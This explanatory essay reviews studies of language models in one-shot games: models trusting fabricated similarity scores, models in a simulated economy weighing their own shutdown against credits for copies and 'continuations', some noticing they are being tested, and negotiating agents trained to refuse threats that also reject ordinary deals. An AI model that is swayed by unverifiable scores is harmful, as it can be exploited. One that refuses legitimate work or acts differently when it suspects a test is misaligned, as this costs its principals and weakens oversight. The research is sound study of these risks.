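The exceptions also fit recognisable arguments. GPT 5.4 mini reasoned that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and kept to this even at 100%. In an excerpt at 100%, Claude used the same argument to conclude that two identical reasoners would both see that defecting is better, and so both would defect. That would explain why its cooperation collapsed at the highest scores, but a few excerpts can't establish that. Under CDT, defecting is the right answer at 100%, so the six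 models that cooperated were wrong.

Each model gave only ten answers at each score, so a cooperation rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 points. That makes the exact height of Claude's peak uncertain, but a fall from 70% to zero is too large to attribute to chance. The models were also mostly cheaper ones run at low reasoning effort, and each decision was a single move in a short text game.

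### Signs of calculation and signs of a cue

Some of the behaviour looks like calculation. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for joint cooperation from 2 to 5 and then to 10, with a matching rise in the reward for defecting against a cooperator, the threshold for *b* fell to 20% and then 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate almost always at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. At Gemini's highest reasoning effort, its gradual rise in cooperation also became a sharp switch near 50%. If a model cooperated only because the other player was similar, we would not expect its choices to follow the payoffs this closely.

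Other results suggest that some models were responding to the wording about similarity. "30% different" means the same as "70% similar", but when the researchers described the score as a difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, and Gemini hardly changed. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some cases when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available, though they defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity.

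Models also had trouble with three players. In that game, each player can put one point into a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A contributor gets half a point back, plus another half for each other player who contributes, so contributing is still the better choice when *b* is above 1/2. Gemini cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude never cooperated. Kundu and colleagues suggest that a score of 50% for each of two other players leaves only a 25% chance that both will follow. That is true, but each player's contribution adds to the payoff separately, so the chance that both follow doesn't affect the average payoff.

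The confusion between agreement and dependence is clearest in the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each loses 10 points. Without a similarity score, most models swerved about 90% of the time. At a similarity of 0%, Gemini swerved 70% of the time and Gemma never did. Kundu and colleagues report one rationale, that a completely different player won't choose the same move, so going straight is safe. This would be true only if 0% similarity guaranteed opposite choices, which would be as strong a link as perfect similarity. If 0% means instead that the choices are unrelated, going straight isn't safe, and two drivers who both reasoned this way would crash.

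### Scores from dice and coins

A score should matter only if its source is relevant to the decision. Kundu and colleagues repeated the test with five of the models (Gemini, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma) and named a source for each score. Seven sources were published tests on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality, career interests, expert academic knowledge and Newcomb-like problems. An eighth was the players' behaviour in this game. The last two were controls in which an outside process rolled dice or tossed coins and recorded the results under each agent's name, without using anything the agent produced.

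The source of the similarity score made little difference. Answers to Newcomb-like problems should be far more informative about choices in a prisoner's dilemma than a preference for driving buses, yet with them cooperation began at only slightly lower scores. When the prompt named a source, Claude's odd curve disappeared, and Claude cooperated at high rates from about 60% similarity upwards.

Gemini and Claude also cooperated more as the dice and coin scores rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to superstition. Cooperating at 100% may be slightly more reasonable than that, because two fair coins almost never match a hundred times in a row, so a model might infer from a perfect match that both records belonged to the same system.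 That can't explain why Gemini and Claude responded to lower scores.

An agent that accepts any score is easy to exploit. Someone could show it a false score of 90% and then defect, gaining two points and leaving the agent worse off. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate agents in real use, and advise against relying on scores that can't be checked.

### Models that judge their own similarity

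The researchers then replaced the invented scores with real ones. They gave the five models 150 questions from each of four tests and measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer. They also asked each model to read another model's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own, and to rate from 0 to 100 how similar the two models' decision-making was. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma knowing only the resulting score.

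Most scores of both kinds were high, between 62% and 99%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models' answers seldom matched. Scores based on those answers led the models to defect against each other almost always, for an average payoff of 1.02, where 1 is joint defection and 2 is joint cooperation. When the models themselves rated their similarity on the same test, the scores were much higher and the average payoff was 1.62. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on the test or the model being judged. They were consistently lower when the judge saw only the other model's answers, so a large part of the apparent similarity came from how the reasoning read.

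Kundu and colleagues conclude that models can judge themselves substantially more similar than their answers indicate. Part of the gap may arise because the question asked about decision-making style, and two mathematicians can approach a problem in the same way and get different answers. Different answers to a hard mathematics question are also weak evidence that two agents will choose differently in a simple game, so the low scores weren't necessarily right. Neither kind of score measured how far one player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma was evidence about the other's. The higher payoffs don't show that the choices were linked, because any label that leads both players to cooperate will raise their payoffs, even if it is inaccurate.

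### Sharing a birthday

People also respond to irrelevant similarities. *Minimal conditions for the creation of a unit relationship* (1998) reports two studies in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma if they believed that their fictitious opponent shared their birthday. They also reacted more negatively to betrayal by such an opponent, and paid less attention to how their own gains compared with the other player's.

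A shared birthday is no better evidence of linked choices than a coin toss. But the participants may have cooperated because they cared about the other player, not because they misjudged the evidence. With the payoffs above, someone who values the other player's points more than half as much as her own has a good reason to cooperate even if their choices aren't linked. The strong reaction to betrayal suggests that participants felt this kind of social bond.

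The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for a different reason. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the justifications in that reasoning. Maximising one's own points was prominent at every score, and concern for the players' combined points was mostly absent. The argument that players in the same position would reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the models cooperated because they expected the other player's decision to match theirs, so the strength of the evidence for a match matters more for them than for the birthday mates.

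### Trust or confusion

Gemini and Claude may have followed a sound decision rule but trusted a false statement in the prompt. Even in the coin-toss condition, the prompt stated that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 80% similar to the model's own, and that this figure described how similarly the two reasoned about the same strategic problem. A person might also accept a clear conclusion from a source that seemed informed, despite an odd account of where the conclusion came from.

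The reply is a good one for the first experiment, where the models had only the statement to go on, but it is weaker for the coins and dice. There, the prompt told the models to think hard about how important the test was, and explained that the agents' own responses played no part in the results. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly drew the right conclusion from the same text. Trust also doesn't easily explain why models cooperated when no score was available, although a model that considered every score from 0% to 100% equally likely would put *b* at 50% on average and so be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

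A cleaner test would drop the statement about similar decision-making and give only the facts. One version of the game could describe two agents that each cooperate half the time and agree in 82% of games, and another two agents that each cooperate 90% of the time and also agree in 82%. EDT recommends defecting in the second version but cooperating in the first, where cooperation is worth 0.64 and defection 0.36. A model that goes by the agreement rate will make the same choice in both. So will a model that follows CDT, because it defects in both, so the test is informative only about models that sometimes cooperate because of a link.

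It would also help to have each model predict the other player's move twice, once assuming that the model itself cooperates and once assuming that it defects. If a model predicts that the two moves are linked because the players' coin tosses matched, it has misread the evidence. If it predicts no link and cooperates anyway, the word "similar" is affecting its choice in some other way, perhaps through a habit from training or something like the bond between people who share a birthday. Kundu and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show whether training rewarded such a habit.

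## Cooperating only with exact copies

An agent that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would not be misled by a similarity score from dice or coins. Game theorists studied this rule long before language models existed, in games between programs that can read each other's code. The rule is very hard to exploit, but it gives up the benefits of cooperation if two programs differ at all. It can also cooperate when evidential decision theory (EDT) would defect, because the choices of two copies that choose at random may be only weakly correlated.

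### Programs that compare their code

Suppose two people each write a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's code before it moves. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) traces the earliest cooperative solution to McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004), who each describe a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

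If both people submit this program, each earns 1 point. Anyone who submits a different program faces defection and earns 0 at best, so neither person gains by switching. This argument doesn't depend on a disputed decision theory, because the choice of program causally affects the other program's move. Even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who expected the other person to submit this program would submit it too. The program also never scores −1, because it cooperates only with a program that will also cooperate.

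However, the programs compare text, not behaviour. If someone adds a comment (a note for human readers) or a new version number to one of them, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each earns 0. The same happens if two people have the same idea but write it in different words.

Agents built on language models can differ in many more ways. Kundu and colleagues explain that two of them are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, quantization (the rounding of the model's stored numbers to save memory), software organising their work, and prompt. A different date in one prompt would mean they were not exact copies, though it would rarely change how a model plays a prisoner's dilemma.

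Kundu and colleagues base their theory on *b*, the probability that another player makes the same change of strategy. In this theory, small differences between players lower their payoffs only slightly. In a stable outcome of a symmetric two-player game, each player falls short of the best result the two could get by acting alike by at most (1 − *b*) times the range of payoffs. If *b* is 0.95 and payoffs run from −1 to 2, the shortfall is at most 0.15 points. A player who cooperates only with exact copies loses a whole point as soon as the other player differs at all.

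### Testing behaviour instead of text

Later programs test what the other program will do. One rule, from a 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell, is to cooperate "if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent".

Barasz and colleagues had described a related program in 2014. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even if their code looks quite different. Each needs a proof about the other, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that such proofs exist. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true provided that it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, which makes it true.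 By Löb's theorem it is therefore provable, so both programs cooperate. Critch extended the result in 2019 to programs with limited computing power.

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed another program, which runs the other player's program against itself and copies the resulting move. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Eventually one of the nested simulations does so, and every program above it copies that move. A program that always defects can therefore exploit it 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.05 points.

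All these tests need the other agent's full code, which is seldom available, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. If the agents are neural networks, at least one would also have to take in a network at least as large as itself. Full access also allows a great many stable outcomes, some of which are worse for everyone than ordinary play.

### A graded measure of difference

Their alternative gives each agent a single number that measures how different the two agents' policies are in the decision at hand. Unlike the scores Kundu and colleagues invented, this number depends on the policies. The simplest policy cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise. When both agents use such policies, the number each receives is the gap between their thresholds plus random noise drawn separately for each agent.

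Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, and that the noise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap becomes 0.1 and each player sees a number between 0.1 and 1.1. The first player now cooperates 80% of the time, and the other, whose threshold is still 1, cooperates 90%. The first player gains 0.2 points by cooperating less and loses 0.3 because the other player also cooperates less. In the earlier examples, cooperating gives the other player only 2 points, so the gain and the loss would both be 0.2 and the player would be indifferent.

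A player that cooperates only when the difference is zero has a threshold of 0 in this game. Noise almost always pushes the observed difference above zero, so the player defects even against an exact copy. Joint defection is also stable, as is any common threshold between 0 and 1. The stable outcomes also depend on the shape of the noise. If it follows a bell curve and cooperating gives the other player 2 points, the players can cooperate at most half the time in a stable outcome.

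Oesterheld and colleagues prove that showing players a single number for how much their policies differ can support as much cooperation as giving them full access to each other's code. For any outcome that gives each player at least what the other could not prevent it from getting, some measure of difference makes that outcome stable. But the proof chooses the measure to suit the outcome. It sets the difference to 0 if both players submitted exactly the prescribed policies and to 1 otherwise, which is again a test for an exact match. Measures chosen this way can even make lopsided outcomes stable, including one in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only two-thirds of the time. A second theorem rules out such outcomes for measures that meet more natural conditions, one of which is that a policy is never closer to another policy than to its own copy. In games like the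 prisoner's dilemma above, the best stable outcome then gives both players the same payoff.

The learning experiments used a harder version of the game, in which each player's action was a mathematical function. The closer the function came to a target, the more the player cooperated. Full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection −5. Two neural networks took turns improving against each other's current policy. When they started from random settings, they generally ended up both defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. Random networks don't follow a rule of cooperating with similar players, and a player benefits from adopting that rule only if the other player already follows it.

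The researchers then had each network practise against copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. The networks cooperated almost fully after this practice, but quickly lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 reached a partly cooperative outcome, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

In all 28 runs, training on exact copies and unrelated programs produced a policy that cooperated at small differences and moved gradually towards defection as the difference grew, even though such training could have produced an exact-copy rule. This result may not carry over to language models. The networks received the difference as a number, and a network's output usually changes smoothly with such an input, whereas a language model might read only that the other player is "a copy" or "an updated version". Oesterheld and colleagues worry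 more about the opposite error, in which a network that has only learned to tell copies from random opponents cooperates with trained opponents that are too unlike it.

### When a copy is a poor partner

Two copies may be only weakly linked if each makes its own random draw, as in the experiment on Kimi K2.6. At the usual payoffs, EDT recommends defecting both when the model knows its own probability of cooperating, *p*, and when it considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely.

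With every value equally likely, the chance that the model cooperates is the average of *p*, which is 1/2, and the chance that both copies cooperate is the average of *p*², which is 1/3. If it cooperates, its copy therefore cooperates with probability (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. If it defects, its copy cooperates with probability 1/3. The expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3
- defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

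The model's choice shifts the probability that its copy cooperates by only 1/3, and under EDT, the model should cooperate in this game only if the shift is more than 1/2. A shift of 1/3 would be enough if cooperating gave the other player more than 3 points for each point the model gave up. But the shift shrinks as the model sees more of its own earlier answers to the same prompt. After ten answers, it is 1/13, whatever those answers were.

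An updated model that matches the first one's choice 95% of the time, whichever choice that is, gives a shift of 0.9. By EDT's standard, it is a far better partner than the exact copy in this example, but an exact-copy rule accepts the copy and rejects the updated model. Functional decision theory (FDT) can rate the copy more favorably. If *p* itself counts as the output of the shared procedure, two copies earn *p* points each on average, so the procedure should set *p* to 1.

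Even closely linked copies can do badly if they need to act differently. For example, two robots might have to search two rooms and earn a point each only if they pick different rooms. Copies that always make the same choice earn nothing, while copies that toss separate coins succeed half the time.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models one-shot games and told each model only that the other player ran the same model. They scored results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. Several small models with downloadable weights scored below −0.5 in two-player games that rewarded choosing differently, but above 0 in games that rewarded matching. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the two strongest models, reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. In the prisoner's dilemma,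 most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. The experiment had no condition in which the other player was a different model, so it can't show how much of this cooperation depended on facing a copy.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) suggests that being a copy matters less to current models than expecting the same decision. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and varied whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. A model following an exact-copy rule would have cooperated less with the stranger. However, the models were told whether the other player would reach the same conclusion and did not have to work it out.

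### Continuations and forks

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026), Perrault and Wilder tested whether the description of a copy changes how a model treats it. They placed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy. Each instance earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits per round for its computing. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down permanently. The model chooses between two packages of work that determine what it and another model will do and earn.

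The prompt describes the other model in one of seven ways. Two are the model's "own continuation" and "a fork" of it, both described as having the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same context window (the text it has in front of it), including the present choice. The other five are another instance of the same model with a different history, a different model, a different model with similar goals, one with similar capabilities, and one that has mostly spent its spare resources on video games.

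In one choice, the model has 9 credits and the other model has 20. The model can take a task that pays 1 credit, which just covers its costs, or it can earn nothing and shut down so that the other model receives 10,000 credits. In a second choice, the other model will shut down unless it earns 1 credit, but the model can take 100 credits for itself instead. Two more choices test how the model values credits for itself against credits for the other model, and whether it will give up tasks it prefers so that the other model gets more of its own preferred tasks.

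None of these choices is a prisoner's dilemma, because the other model makes no decision. In the basic version, it also never learns what the first model chose. The study therefore measures regard for others as well as strategic reasoning, and a model may answer generously without considering its choices linked to its copy's.

GPT-5.6 Sol treated the two kinds of copy very differently:

| Choice | "Continuation" | "Fork" |
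|---|---|---|
| Value of the other model's credits | Equal to its own | Equal to its own |
| Shuts down so that the other gets 10,000 credits | At a high rate | Almost never |
| Takes 100 credits and lets the other shut down | At a high rate | Less often |
| Gives up preferred tasks for the other | About half the time | Less often |

With a continuation, Sol behaved as if it were maximizing the pair's total, regardless of which of them survived. Perrault and Wilder argue that strategic reasons can't explain the difference, because a fork is as predictable as a continuation and helping it is just as useful. They attribute the difference to regard for the other model, which grows when the wording suggests a closer relationship.

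Sol may also have read "continuation" as its own future, in which case shutting down one instance so that the next has 10,000 credits would be self-interest. The basic prompt makes this harder to judge because it seems to contradict itself, stating first that the copy's context includes the present choice and then that the copy won't receive the question or the answer. On either reading, one word changed Sol's choice even though the stated weights and history were the same.

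However, Sol also valued credits for a different model with similar goals as highly as its own, and it valued credits for another instance of Sol with a different history less. When the prompt stated that future partners would see its choices, Sol gave away more credits and more of its preferred tasks, which suggests a concern for reputation, but it was no more willing to shut down.

GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol. It put some value on keeping every kind of partner running, both in private and in public, and gave more to partners unlike itself when its choices were public. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. It valued others' credits as much as its own and accepted shutdown to keep other models running, and making its choices public changed little. The main exception was the model that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down.

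### Copies in repeated evaluations

A further version of the prompt comes closest to testing strategic cooperation. It describes the economy as a simulated evaluation used in training, and says that each model's reward is the number of credits it accumulates, averaged over many episodes. A policy of helping copies can increase each model's average reward here. Suppose each copy is the chooser as often as the recipient. The copies then average 5,000 credits from this choice if they all accept shutdown so that the other gets 10,000, compared with half a credit if they all refuse.

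Sol and GLM became less cooperative instead. Sol mostly kept what it could, though it still put some value on credits for its continuation or for a model with similar goals, and gave preferred tasks to its continuation. Perrault and Wilder infer that neither model's cooperation depends on being able to predict its copies. The evidence for that is limited, because the added text also makes a model's own credits the measure of success, which is a simpler reason to keep them. A model that reasoned by CDT would keep them too.

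Fable, by contrast, began to value credits for its continuation or fork above credits for other partners. It also became more willing to let copies, or a model with similar goals, shut down in exchange for credits. Both changes raise the group's total, although they look inconsistent, because the second trades 1 credit for 100. Fable's preference for its continuation and fork is the closest result in the study to an exact-copy rule, but it could equally come from a correct calculation, because the averaged reward makes helping copies worthwhile.

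The models' written reasoning doesn't settle which explanation is right. When GLM's behaviour changed, its full reasoning usually mentioned the motive the researchers were testing, such as reputation. Only summaries of Sol's reasoning were available, and several changes in its behaviour hardly appeared in them.

Some models' answers also mentioned that the setting was artificial. GLM referred to a test or simulation in 19% of the basic cases and 46% of those in the repeated evaluation. Fable did so in 4% and 29%, and Sol in only 4 of 400 answers across all versions. One of Fable's results, on shutting down for its continuation when choices are public, is based on five answers because it refused to respond in the other 43 cases. Perrault and Wilder found that changes in framing can greatly alter the models' behaviour, and they present the results mainly to demonstrate methods for studying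 future, more autonomous agents.

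## Refusing legitimate deals as if they were threats

AI systems that negotiate will sometimes receive threats. Developers have a good reason to train them to refuse, because few people will bother to threaten an agent they know won't give in. But threats and ordinary offers can have the same form, so a system that learned to refuse from examples of threats may also turn down deals that would benefit it.

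### Why a known policy of refusing can pay

Suppose a threatener demands 30 from a target and says it will harm the target by 50 if the target refuses. The threatener would lose 10 by carrying out the threat.

| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | +30 | −30 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | −10 | −50 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

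Once a target has received the threat and is sure that the threatener will carry it out, paying 30 is better for the target than losing 50. But a threatener who knows in advance that the target will refuse can expect to lose 10 by carrying out the threat or gain nothing by backing down, so it has no reason to make the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that coercion becomes less productive if the coercer knows that the victim won't yield.

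The target doesn't have to refuse every time. If it pays with probability *p*, and the threatener always carries out its threats, a threat earns 30*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 10 on average. That is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a target known to pay 20% of the time is not worth threatening. Occasional payment is riskier if the threatener may be bluffing. A bluffer loses nothing when the target refuses, so any chance of payment makes bluffing worthwhile.

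Deterrence fails if the threatener can't see the target's policy of refusing. A criminal who sends the same demand to thousands of companies doesn't know which of them will refuse. Deterrence also fails if the threatener has committed itself first. Ellsberg (1968) observes in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that threats are somewhat implausible because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener must make them plausible enough. One way is to have a program do the harm automatically unless the money arrives. The target then loses 50 if it refuses, however well known its policy is.

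Let *f* be the share of would-be threateners who go ahead whatever the target's policy is, and suppose they all carry out their threats. A target that always refuses loses 50*f* per would-be threatener, while one that always pays loses 30, because all of them will threaten it. Refusing is therefore better if *f* is below 60%, the ratio of the demand to the harm. This threshold can be much lower. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can destroy Bob's entire $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and demands $1,000 not to. If Bob faced many people like Alice, refusing would be better only if fewer than 10% of them would go ahead regardless of his policy.

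Two sides can also make incompatible commitments. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Similarly, if a threatener commits to punishing refusal and its target commits to refusing, both get their worst outcome in the table.

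The three decision theories differ on what to do once a threat has arrived. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends adopting a visible policy of refusal beforehand, because the policy causes threateners to stay away. If a one-off threat arrives anyway, CDT recommends paying, since refusing can no longer prevent the threat. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends paying if the target is certain that the harm will follow a refusal and nothing else is at stake. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing if the threatener acted on a prediction of the target's choice. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discusses a blackmail case in which FDT recommends refusing.

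### What makes a proposal a threat

A threat and an offer can both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even "your money or your life" could come from a robber or a pharmaceutical company. The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare what happens if the recipient refuses with a *baseline*, the situation they would otherwise be in. Refusing a threat would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, but refusing an offer would not.

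In his 1969 article "Coercion", Robert Nozick described the baseline for telling threats from offers as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People who keep their wallets normally stay unharmed, so a robber who demands "your money or your life" is making a threat. People who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one, so a travel agent who sells them one is making an offer.

However, "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Kiener calls these the statistical and moral baselines in *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave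 at all. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one.

The philosopher Michael Gorr argued that if preferences matter when the two baselines differ, they should matter in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so on this view a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills would be making a coercive threat.

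Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* is the standard work on the subject, uses a moral baseline. He counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and as coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable alternative to giving in. By this test, an employer who says he will fire an employee for refusing sex is making a threat, but one who says he will fire an employee for not doing the job is not. But the test has trouble with justified coercion. Kiener explains that opponents of moral definitions think a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces people just as a robber does, though legitimately.

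In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Elhauge (2016) distinguishes threats from warnings by prediction alone. He calls a threat *contrived* if the speaker would not have taken the threatened action had it been impossible to make the threat. Otherwise it is a warning, which gives both sides a chance to agree on something better. The test doesn't depend on the speaker's wording. A contrived threat need not be a bluff, because making it can give the speaker new reasons to carry it out, such as protecting a reputation. Elhauge applies the test only to otherwise lawful actions, so it isn't meant to settle cases like the slave owner's.

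A moral baseline helps to decide whether the speaker is wronging the recipient, while a predictive one helps to decide whether a policy of refusing will prevent the harm. If the slave owner would carry out the beatings anyway, the slave gains nothing by refusing the task, however unjust the proposal is. Wertheimer allows for several baselines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explains that on his view the choice depends on what is at issue. For an agent deciding whether to refuse, the predictive baseline usually matters more. Harm that a speaker would have no reason to cause except to influence the listener is nearly always contrived in Elhauge's sense, and a known policy of refusal can deter it.

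### A rule that refuses too much

Suppose a developer trains a system on messages from robbers, blackmailers and hackers, and rewards it each time it refuses. The system would get full reward whether it learned "refuse threats" or "refuse any demand where I would lose something by refusing", because both rules lead to refusal in every training case.

A supplier might ask 60 for goods that are worth 100 to a customer, and say that it will otherwise sell them elsewhere. The customer gains 40 by accepting and nothing by refusing. Like a threat, the offer combines a demand with a loss for refusing. But the supplier has another buyer, so a reputation for refusing wouldn't change what it does. If no other buyer would pay 60, a customer who held out might get a lower price, but the broad rule would reject that price too.

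The total cost depends on how common threats are. Suppose a company's negotiating agent deals with ten such suppliers and ten people who would make the threat described earlier if they expected the agent to pay, and that everyone knows the agent's policy.

| Policy | From the suppliers | From the threateners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | +400 | −300 | +100 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
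| Refuse only threats | +400 | 0 | +400 |

Refusing everything is better than accepting everything only if threateners outnumber suppliers by more than four to three. But if training contains only threats, refusing everything looks as good as the best policy in the table.

A rule that compares proposals with the normal course of events could classify a price rise as a threat, because it leaves the customer worse off than before. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this was a mistake. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his work, explains that a merchant who raises prices is only making a worse offer. Frankfurt compares the proposal with what would have happened if the merchant had never intervened. If the goods are worth 100 to the customer and the price rises from 60 to 70, the customer still gains 30 by buying. Frankfurt makes an exception for a seller who has the buyer in his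 power, which requires that the buyer can't easily get the goods elsewhere, needs them to avoid serious harm, and faces an unfair price.

Price rises are harder to judge when the parties already have a contract. Suppose the contract price is 60, and the supplier says it will stop deliveries unless the customer pays 75. If its costs have risen to 70, it loses 10 on every delivery and, leaving aside penalties for breach, would stop anyway. At the new price, the supplier gains 5 per delivery and the customer gains 25. If the supplier's costs are still 40, stopping would forgo a profit of 20 per delivery, so the announcement is a contrived threat, although it could send the same letter in either case.

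The same is true of a claimant who writes "pay me 50 or I will sue". Suppose the claimant has a 50% chance of winning 100 in court, and a trial would cost each side 15. On average, the claimant would gain 35 from a trial and the defendant would lose 65, so the claimant would sue even without any prospect of a settlement. Rejecting the letter therefore costs the defendant 15 more on average than paying the 50. Now suppose the chance of winning is only 10%, and the claimant asks for 20. The claimant would lose 5 on average at trial, so the only reason to threaten one is to get a settlement. The defendant would lose 25 on average at trial and may be tempted to pay, but a known policy of refusing would deter claims like this. An agent has to estimate the strength of the claim to tell the two letters apart.

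A strike notice can have the same payoffs as the threat at the start of this section. Suppose the pay rise that the workers want would cost the employer 30, while a strike would cost the employer 50 and the workers 10. If the workers would otherwise stay at work, the strike is also contrived in Elhauge's sense. Yet many people think that workers are entitled to withhold their labour, so the notice is not a threat under a moral baseline. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong uses a pay dispute to show how the parties can disagree about the baseline. The union regards the company's long-standing pay as the default, while management argues that in a declining industry the default should be a profitable company with falling pay.

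The payoffs in a negotiation don't determine whether an AI system that negotiates for an employer should treat strike notices as threats. If workers know the system won't concede, that might discourage strikes called only for leverage, but it won't keep workers who can earn more elsewhere. Whether the employer should use such a policy against a lawful strike is a moral and legal question, and the developer has to answer it before deciding which refusals to reward in training.

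### Extortion worded as a service

A rule that identifies threats by their conditional wording can also miss some. Suppose a firm writes to a shopkeeper that several shops on the street have had fires, and that for 30 a month it can make sure hers doesn't. The message contains no "unless" and mentions no harm that the firm would do. This may be a good offer if the firm sells fire alarms, but if it started the fires, paying rewards it for doing so and encourages it to ask again.

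In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller argues that covert threats have the same underlying conditional structure as open ones. The text may not show that structure, so an agent may need other information, such as who caused the earlier fires.

Speakers can also try to move the baseline by presenting a harm as something that will happen by default. Armstrong gives the example of a negotiator who says that he is happy with the terms but isn't sure he can control his army once it arrives, and asks for help in preventing the harm. A concession may be worthwhile if he really can't control the army, but if he can, his statement is a threat.

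Another of Armstrong's examples is a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back for a large sum. This seems to be blackmail, but the couple may have walked into a picture of something else, and the photographer may be charging a fee not to publish it. Or perhaps only photographers who wait around places where couples meet can make a living, even if none goes there to photograph them. A known policy of refusing to pay would reduce the number of photographers in such places, but it wouldn't prevent accidental pictures.

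### Redirecting threats

Besides refusing, another proposal for reducing the damage from threats is to give an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim that its owner doesn't care about. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob could instruct his AI agent to care just as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. She could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

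In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow such an instruction without changing their behaviour elsewhere. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and an irrelevant threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and measured how closely a model's response to the money-burning threat matched its original response to the ordinary one.

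They compared three main methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model further on example answers, so that it would respond to a money-burning threat as it did to an ordinary threat.
- **Three-step scaffolding** used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation.

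Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step method a close second and the simple prompt much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also generally avoided making models more likely to give in to irrelevant threats, while the simple prompt's results varied by model.

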